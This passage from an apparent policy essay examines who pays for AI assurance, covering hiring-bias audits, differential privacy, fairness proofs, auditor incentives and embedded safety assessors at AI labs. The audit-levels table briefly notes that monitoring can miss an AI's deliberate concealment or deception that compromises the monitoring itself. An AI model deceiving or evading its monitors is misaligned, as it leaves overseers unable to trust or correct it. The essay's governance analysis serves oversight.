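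Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reached a similar conclusion in its March 2026 report, *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The report argues that demand for independent assurance doesn't reflect its value, and that existing demand is driven by regulation, liability or market expectations. Pratt's post about the report, *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, lists four reasons for low demand: unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what assurance offers, little knowledge of the risks of new systems, and fear of exposing trade secrets. At a workshop in Glasgow, 52% of participants called low demand one of the biggest gaps in the field. Customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service, although agents can fail in ways that tests before release don't catch.

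Pratt says that deployers do care about risk and blames low demand on the immaturity of the field, which is a different explanation from the model's. Better information will raise demand if deployers simply don't know what assurance can do, but a perfectly informed deployer who bears only 5% of the harm will still decline. The surveys don't separate these explanations, and both are probably true of some companies.

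*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees expected regulation and market forces to be the main reasons the field would adopt professional standards. As governments on both sides of the Atlantic move towards deregulation, the study advises assurance providers to explain how their services help clients win customers and revenue. The interviewees disagreed about who should accredit assessors, and doubted that accreditation would solve every problem.

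Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to want a larger market. The British government wants the industry to grow, the interviewees work in it, and people who attend an assurance workshop are likely to believe in assurance. Their reports are good evidence that sellers find customers hard to persuade, but weaker evidence that the customers are wrong. Galois, which also sells to reluctant clients, concluded that most of the proof projects it had discussed weren't worth their cost.

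### Companies that buy proofs without being told to

Some companies pay for formal verification although no regulator requires it. Amazon spent four years rebuilding the program that decides whether to permit each request to its cloud services. It wrote the new version in Dafny so that it could prove the program correct, and put it into service in 2024. The program makes about a billion decisions a second, and the new version ran three times as fast as the old one.

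Amazon's decision to buy proofs doesn't mean a seller of hiring filters will buy them, because Amazon has three advantages. It would bear much of the harm from a flaw itself, since letting strangers read customers' files could drive away the businesses that pay for the service. One proof covers a huge number of requests, so the cost per decision is tiny. The specification is clear because the rules for access are already written in a formal language.

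Cryptocurrency projects are harder to reconcile with the theory that markets buy too little assurance. Many are small and couldn't repay their users after a large theft, yet the industry has spent tens of millions of dollars on verification. This is probably because depositors can see a theft within minutes and move their money elsewhere. Balancer's developer is closing after the attack, so its loss went well beyond any compensation a court might have ordered. Reputation can therefore give firms much of the incentive that liability would when failures are sudden, public and easy to trace.

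Supporters of market-based AI governance want to extend this pressure to other products. They argue that if developers published safety information in a standard form, insurers, investors and large customers could reward the safer ones, though they don't claim that markets alone would protect the public. Catalini and colleagues also expect buyers to pay more for work with a trustworthy record of how it was produced. Both arguments are plausible when the harm falls on the people paying. But an applicant rejected by a hiring filter isn't a customer, investor or insurer, so standard disclosures help them only if someone with money at stake cares about the result.

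### When companies buy too much

Markets can also produce too many certificates. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that people may pay for a qualification to prove their ability even if they learn nothing from it. Suppose 90% of AI developers are careful, and buyers would pay $100,000 for a careful developer's product and $60,000 for a careless one's. Without certificates, every product sells for the average, $96,000. An assessor then offers a certificate that costs a careful developer $15,000 and a careless one $50,000, because it must tidy up its records first.

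Once buyers expect a certificate, a careful developer without one looks careless and gets only $60,000. So all the careful developers pay for one, and each keeps $85,000 instead of $96,000. The careless developers don't think it's worth buying and get $60,000. Both groups are worse off, and no product is safer. The certificate would be worth having if it made the products safer, or if careful developers would otherwise leave the market, as sellers of good cars did in Akerlof's example.

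Formal verification signals that a developer is careful only because it costs careless developers more. AI-written proofs could remove that difference. If almost any developer can get a valid proof of some easy property for a few thousand dollars, the label "formally verified" no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, and buyers have to ask which property the developer proved.

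## Do diffuse harms get less assurance than physical ones?

If companies buy assurance mainly against losses they would bear themselves, they will buy less of it for harms spread across many people who each lose little. Evidence from hiring, privacy and credit mostly fits that prediction. But nobody seems to have compared spending on assurance against diffuse and physical harms of equal size, and diffuse harms probably get less partly because fairness is harder to specify than a safe distance between two aircraft.

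### A claim that could be false

The claim is that people spend less on assurance when a harm is spread across many victims who each lose little, even if the total harm is just as large and the relevant properties are just as provable. At the value of $14.2 million per death used earlier, one death is as large a harm as 2,840 job applicants losing $5,000 each. The claim would be wrong if developers spent about the same on equally provable guarantees against these two risks.

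People often contrast physical harm with diffuse harm, but the two aren't opposites.

| | Victims lose enough to act | Harm spread thinly |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | An aircraft collision | Illegal exhaust fumes from millions of cars |
| Not physical | The $128 million theft from Balancer | A hiring filter that wrongly rejects thousands |

Volkswagen put software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The pollution shortened lives, but no doctor could trace a death to a particular car. The cheating lasted for years, until researchers at West Virginia University, funded by a non-profit group, measured the exhaust on the road. The integrity levels for car software deal with accidents, so the emissions software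 did not need the kind of evidence required for software that could cause a crash.

But cloud providers and cryptocurrency projects pay for formal proofs to guard against losses that injure nobody. So how thinly the harm is spread may matter more than whether it is physical, although a handful of examples can't establish that.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer that screens applicants with an automated tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

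The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. That is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats anything lower as a sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply whatever ratio it publishes.

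These audits are statistical rather than formal, so they measure outcomes for one set of applicants without guaranteeing anything about the next. They are good evidence on whether employers will pay for assurance against a diffuse harm, but only indirect evidence on whether employers would pay for a proof.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as job seekers would. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by not posting an audit, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

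The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. At an illustrative audit price of $20,000, an employer that cares only about the fine would buy and post the audit if it saw at least a 3.7% chance of paying the maximum for a whole year. In mid-2025, two years after the law took effect, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

Employers also have a reason to hide an audit they have paid for. A published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants sue under discrimination law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine. Several auditors told researchers that clients had bought an audit and then declined to post it. The number of posted audits therefore understates how many employers buy one.

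By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 published reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

The quality of the audits varied. One auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, which can change the impact ratio a lot. Suppose the example with 100 men and 100 women had another 25 applicants who hadn't stated their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and their impact ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Using this method, Gerchick and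 colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the known ones.

Hiring still gets more attention than many other uses of AI. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent bias audits and regulations focus on consequential decisions such as hiring. It instead looks for bias in everyday activities, where each loss is probably even smaller.

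### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and in December 2025 judged the city's system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

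The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). This was partly because of the city's telephone hotline, where 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools never reached the department. But even if real calls failed at the same rate, two complaints would imply only about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people. Most rejected applicants can't tell whether a tool treated them unfairly, and Local Law 144 gives them no right to sue.

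Besides diffuse harm, a lack of expertise and money could explain the weak enforcement. Mayuga (2025), the department's head at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. That can happen with any law, but a council under pressure from angry victims might have found the money.

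The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department declined to study why complaints are so rare. Their firm conducts bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions a priority.

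### A formal guarantee for privacy

Privacy is a better test, because differential privacy gives a formal guarantee against a harm that is usually both non-physical and diffuse. The definition given earlier limits how much one record can change the result of a procedure $M$. Large projects use a slightly weaker version:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

As before, $D$ and $D'$ are data sets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible results. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the main bound. With $\epsilon = 2$, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 7.4. If a model trained without your record has a 1% chance of producing some tell-tale output, including your record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%.

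The largest buyer so far is probably the US Census Bureau, which added random noise to the published results of the 2020 census. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identify anyone, and its staff had shown that its older methods might not prevent this. They reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census and, using commercial data, confirmed the identities of about 17% of the population. Critics replied that guesswork would have produced many of the same matches.

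Taxpayers paid for the new system as part of a census that cost about $14 billion. The Bureau doesn't seem to have published a separate price for the privacy guarantee. The system made figures for small areas less accurate, which affected people who use them, such as town planners and officials who draw electoral districts. State populations stayed exact, but some city blocks appeared to contain children and no adults. For areas with at least 500 people, the Bureau aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of its share in the true count at least 95% of the time. Alabama sued to stop the method, but a federal court refused to block it.

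To keep the data that accurate, the Bureau had to accept a weak guarantee. For the figures used to draw electoral districts, $\epsilon$ was 19.61 in total, which makes the factor about 330 million. With a factor that large, the formula would give no protection in the example with a 1% chance. Defenders argue that real attackers know much less than the formula assumes. That may be true, but protection that depends on what attackers don't know is not formally guaranteed.

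Google paid for a much stronger guarantee on a much less important product. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained at $\epsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, which Google released openly. Training limited how far any one example could change the weights, then added noise to hide the influence that remained. Very large batches reduce the effect of that noise, so each step used about 518,000 text sequences. The training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

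VaultGemma correctly answered 51.8% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, correctly answered 71.3%. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. Privacy protection accounts for only part of these gaps, because Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. But they detected no memorised text when they tested it with about a million samples of its training data, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some.

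The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. If someone's address appears in three sequences, the three factors multiply to about 400, so a 1% chance could in principle rise to certainty. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times.

A company can save much of the computing by applying differential privacy only when it adapts an existing model to its own data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports the effect on a model with two billion parameters, tested on whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 87.2% without differential privacy to 78.9% at $\epsilon = 3$ and 79.6% at $\epsilon = 8$. Weakening the guarantee from a factor of 20 to a factor of almost 3,000 recovered less than one percentage point, so a buyer who wants accuracy may prefer no guarantee to a weak one.

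So some organizations do pay for formal assurance against diffuse harms to privacy, but these buyers had unusual reasons. The Census Bureau had a legal duty and public money, and Google gained research results and publicity. Apple has used differential privacy since 2016 to learn, for example, which emoji people use most, and it advertises its respect for privacy. The guarantee also helps a company collect data that customers might otherwise refuse to share, so the company benefits even if it would bear none of the harm from a leak.

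### Proving that a model is fair

A fairness specification can be as precise as one for an aircraft controller. For a network that scores loan applications, the specification might require that two applicants who differ only in sex always get the same decision. A verifier can check this by running two copies of the network side by side and searching for a pair of such applicants whose decisions differ. The second copy doubles the number of neurons that could be either on or off. With 20 such neurons in each copy, the number of combinations to check rises, in the worst case, from about a million to about a trillion.

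Researchers have mostly verified small networks. Fairify, a verifier from 2023, was built for specifications like this one, and its developers tested it on 25 networks with at most a few hundred neurons each. The networks used public data on loan applicants, incomes and a bank's marketing calls. VeriFair, from 2019, handled a far larger network that recognises sketches, but it relies on sampling, so its results hold only with high probability. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that verification research in general concentrates on simple networks that poorly represent those in real use. But credit models are often small, so size is a weaker reason for leaving them unverified than it is for chatbots.

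A lender can avoid the need for a verifier by leaving the applicant's sex out of the input, as with the hiring filter's employment dates. But the decision can still depend on something correlated with sex, such as a career break. Some laws deal with such substitutes one at a time. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Leaving zip codes out costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the groups fare equally well.

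Equal treatment of groups is harder to guarantee because it depends on who applies. A proof about the network alone can't establish an impact ratio, so researchers also have to assume a mathematical description of the applicants. The proof holds only if that description is right. For this property, a statistical audit of real applicants may be better evidence than a proof.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) avoids that assumption with a "fairness shield", a program that monitors a series of decisions and overrides some of them. Suppose a company has ten male and ten female applicants and wants the women's selection rate to be at least 80% of the men's. The hiring tool has selected five men and three women, and one woman is left. The shield must select her, whatever her score. More generally, it chooses overrides that guarantee the rule holds at the end while interfering as little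 as possible.

The European Union and the Austrian state of Styria helped fund this work. Cano Córdoba tested it on four public data sets, not on a working hiring system. An American employer probably couldn't legally use it, because federal law forbids employers from adjusting test scores or pass marks by race or sex.

No lender or employer seems to have announced that it bought a formal proof of fairness. The closest commercial product may be a type of credit-scoring neural network that Equifax, a credit bureau, launched in 2018. Equifax constrains the network during training to be monotonic, so more missed payments, for instance, can never improve the score. This mathematical guarantee doesn't establish fairness between groups, but it is useful to lenders because American law requires them to tell rejected borrowers why they were rejected. Although each rejection is a small loss to one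 person, this duty creates demand for models whose decisions lenders can explain.

### How the EU checks hiring tools and regulated products

The EU's AI Act classes AI for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It does the same for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts if those products already need an outside assessment. Both groups must meet the same main technical requirements, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. But the Act lets the provider of a hiring or credit system check its own compliance.

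| | Hiring and credit systems | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | By the provider itself | Normally by an outside body |
| Original start of duties | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Start after the July 2026 amendment | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |

The delay matters more for the hiring and credit systems, even though their duties still start earlier. A maker of medical devices already needs approval under product safety law, so an outside body can examine the device in the meantime. Employers and lenders must still follow discrimination and data protection law, but those laws generally don't require an outsider to check a system before it is used.

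This pattern fits the claim about diffuse harm, but it could have other causes. The Act's preamble attributes the difference to outside certifiers' long experience with product safety and to the different nature of the risks, and it describes the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase. The difference also doesn't depend only on physical harm, since a company that sells AI for recognising people's faces at a distance may need an outside assessment too, unless it fully follows official standards. The Act doesn't require a formal proof for any of these systems, so the comparison is about independent checking in general.

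Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators to require guarantees before companies can sell machine-learning systems, as they do for other safety-critical software. If a regulator applied that requirement to hiring software, it would first have to decide which kind of fairness the developer must prove.

### Are the specifications missing?

People who doubt the claim about diffuse harm can argue that buyers would pay for proofs of fairness if anyone agreed on what to prove. The disagreement has a mathematical reason. In 2016 and 2017, researchers showed that several attractive definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases.

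Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 200 would fail to repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would. In each group, the lender's model rejects 75% of the people who would fail to repay, and 75% of the people it rejects would have failed to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 200 | 400 |
| Rejected correctly | 150 | 300 |
| Rejected wrongly | 50 | 100 |
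| Share of good borrowers rejected | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 80% | 60% |

A good borrower in group B is 2.7 times as likely to face rejection as one in group A. The lender can't fix this by adjusting the model while keeping the other two figures equal. Let $d$ be the share of a group that would fail to repay, $t$ the share of those people whom the model rejects, and $v$ the share of rejections that are correct. The share of good borrowers rejected is then

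$$f = \frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

If both groups have the same $t$ and $v$ but different $d$, their $f$ must also differ, unless the model never rejects a good borrower or never catches a bad one. The approval rates also give an impact ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule even though its rejections are equally reliable in both groups.

Because definitions of fairness conflict, nobody can prove a model "fair" in every sense. But people can still choose one definition and prove that a model meets it, or leave the choice to a legislature. Aviation regulators also had to choose how many failures to tolerate. Precise rules don't guarantee good assurance either. Volkswagen cheated even though the law set a limit on its cars' nitrogen oxide emissions.

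New York's experience partly supports both explanations. Mayuga said that the bias audit was an "undefined concept" when the law passed. The later rules defined the impact ratio, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they left much to the auditor, including whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Still, employers that wanted to comply could calculate the ratio, and some paid for the calculation and then hid the result. Weak incentives therefore better explain the shortage of published audits. For formal proofs, missing specifications probably matter more, because even a willing employer would struggle to specify fair treatment of groups without making assumptions about who will apply.

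### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could look for places where the incentives change but the specification stays the same. American discrimination law is providing several. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without a job-related reason, even if nobody intended it. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes the order as an attack on one of the few existing ways to hold users of hiring software accountable. New York, by contrast, wrote disparate impact into its own state law in December 2025, as Schwartz and Perry note on their law firm's site.

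The federal change affects every state, while New York's affects only that state. If weak incentives are the problem, employers in New York State should start buying more audits than similar employers in, say, Pennsylvania. If missing specifications are the problem, the gap between the two states should hardly change, because neither has a new definition of fairness. New York City needs a separate comparison because employers there already have to buy audits and the city is strengthening enforcement.

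Lawsuits against software vendors could provide another test. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) says courts are letting such claims proceed, as in a case against the software company Workday, without releasing employers from responsibility. Applicants over 40 are suing Workday together. If they win, many small losses could add up to one large payout, and other vendors would have a reason to test their tools even if the definition of discrimination stayed the same.

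Connecticut will make a milder change to the incentive in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, its law requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. The law doesn't prescribe a measure of bias, so an increase in voluntary testing there would suggest that employers can manage without an official specification.

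The opposite experiment would be to publish a specification and leave the penalties unchanged. The technical standards that European bodies are writing for the AI Act could come close to this, if they include a measurable test of fairness. A jump in spending soon after publication would favour the missing-specification explanation, although some companies would be preparing for December 2027.

All these comparisons would need auditors' sales figures or a confidential survey of employers, because posted audits could mislead. A higher risk of lawsuits may lead employers to test more but publish less.

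The cleanest test for formal proof would leave out fairness and compare organizations that could buy the same theorem about their software. A hospital and a supermarket loyalty scheme, for example, could both buy a proof that no one can open another person's file, and the specification and price would be nearly identical. A leaked medical record can ruin someone's career, while a leaked shopping history usually does its owner very little harm, but the loyalty scheme may have a hundred times as many customers. If hospitals bought the theorem much more often than loyalty schemes with the same total harm at stake, a missing specification couldn't explain the difference.

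## Should developers pay, and who should choose the checker?

Developers should usually pay for evidence about their own systems, but they should not choose who checks it. A company that picks its own assessor can look for a lenient one, and the best experiment on the subject suggests that many companies do. A formal proof is harder to fudge because anyone can rerun the proof checker, but a lenient assessor can still approve a weak specification. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary audits, since nobody seems to have studied how payment affects formal verification.

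### Why charge the developer?

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent them. For a flaw in a model's weights, that party is nearly always the developer, which chose the training data, the tests and the release date. A customer who discovers the flaw can only work around it.

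The developer also knows the system best, and one proof can serve all its customers. If 500 banks use the same gateway, the developer can pay $12,875 once for the proof and the specification review, or about $26 per bank. If each bank paid for the same work separately, together they would spend about $6.4 million.

When developers pay for assurance, they pass most of the cost on to the people who use their products. A developer with $1 billion in annual sales can recover the cost of a $1 million audit by raising its prices 0.1%. As in regulated industries, it can do this easily only if its competitors have to buy audits too.

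### Small firms, open weights and careless customers

A $1 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up with $2 million in sales. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that small start-ups might give up on launching products if they can't manage even a basic audit. The public would then lose some useful products, and large developers would face less competition. Exempting small firms would avoid this, but a small firm's model can do as much damage as a large firm's.

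Open-weight developers, who publish a model's weights for anyone to download, often charge nothing for the model, so they have no price to raise to cover the cost of assurance. Anyone can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and neither a proof nor an audit of the original weights covers the altered ones. A developer couldn't pay for evidence about every future alteration, but it could reasonably pay once, before release, to assess how dangerous the model becomes without its safeguards, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

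Some harms depend mainly on how the customer uses the model. A hospital and a games company may use the same language model, but a wrong answer about a dose matters far more at the hospital. The developer can't write a specification for every use, and the hospital knows its own patients. So it makes sense for the developer to pay for evidence about what every customer relies on, such as keeping customers' accounts separate, and for the hospital to pay for evidence about its own use. The division is less clear when a customer retrains the model, because both the developer and the customer have shaped its behaviour.

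Third-party assessment is a check of a system or its evidence by someone other than its developer or user. The party that pays for the assessment need not choose the assessor. For example, learner drivers pay for their driving test but can't choose the examiner.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat used to let factories choose their own pollution auditors. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative to this system on 473 plants over two years.

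About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

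The old system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking all the measurements cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors probably never took them. Repeat visits showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit, often only just below it. For airborne particles, 59% of plants broke the limit, but auditors in the standard system reported only 7% of plants as doing so.

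Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and the other researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28%.

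The experiment changed the assignment, the fee, the re-checks and the bonus all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could still take money from the plant for a favourable report if nobody re-checked the work. Auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they were re-checked but not randomly assigned.

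In 2015, Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee, whereas in the experiment research funds paid the auditors.

The Gujarat results may not carry over fully to AI. A second technician can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for how deceptive a model may be. A random draw would also have few organisations to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier models. Still, an AI assessor that hopes for more work from a client has the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors had.

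### What an outside check costs

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier AI companies and give rough prices, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Rough price | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of one system over a few weeks or months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months of work with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
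| 3 | Several years of monitoring with full access to the models | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels infeasible and hoped that investment could change this by 2027. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they would gain from more demand for audits.

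From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At lower levels, the company may pay, but the assessor must disclose conflicts of interest. This is a practical compromise, since few others are offering to pay. However, the false reports in Gujarat came from short, cheap audits, so conflicts of interest can matter just as much at level 1.

These prices are for audits, and none includes a formal proof of the model's behaviour. Level 4 would use formal verification in a supporting role, to check the open-source tools that keep tamper-evident logs on the company's computers. Auditors could then rely on those records without trusting the company.

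### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outside assessors to work inside their companies. Anthropic began by hiring the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for this work but says pooled or government funding would be better.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their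 reports, but it can require them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR had worked under stricter terms until then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change any conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers who see only published reviews can't tell how many critical ones a company has blocked.

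In September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about who pays for the pilot and who controls it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally,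 but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce will tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it stresses its right to explain the limits of its work publicly. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

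OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible assessors.

Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent, as the Transluce pilot shows. OpenAI decides who gets access to its unreleased models, and that access is valuable to a research organisation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who need continued access may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. Random assignment would reduce this pressure only if the company had to give the same access to whichever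 assessor the draw selected.

### A levy on developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. At the prices above, $10 million would buy about ten audits at level 2. A start-up that spent $4 million on equipment would contribute only $2,000, which answers much of the objection about small firms.

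An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. As a more encouraging precedent, they cite an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure boilers after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

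A levy gives developers little direct reason to be careful, because a reckless company pays the same percentage as a cautious one. Capital spending is also a rough measure of risk, especially for a small developer that releases a dangerous model's weights. If the levy is voluntary, a company can stay out and still benefit from the public trust the fund creates. If the largest contributors gain influence over the fund, they regain some of the say over who checks them that the fund was supposed to take away.

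### Rewarding auditors for vigilance

Letting a fund choose the auditor doesn't ensure that the auditor works hard. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses game theory to show how paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail to solve this problem.

Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and auditors earn a $1.2 million bounty for catching an unsafe company. Careless auditors never catch any. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the companies can, and they behave safely only when their auditor is careful. A careful auditor therefore finds nothing to report, earns no bounty, and ends up $1 million worse off than a careless one. So auditors stop being careful, and the companies become unsafe again.

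Under what Bova calls vigilant incentives, the government instead pays every auditor $1.2 million and takes the money back from any auditor who fails to catch an unsafe company. The careful auditor keeps the payment and makes $200,000. The careless auditor's client behaves unsafely, so that auditor loses the payment and makes nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of a careful audit.

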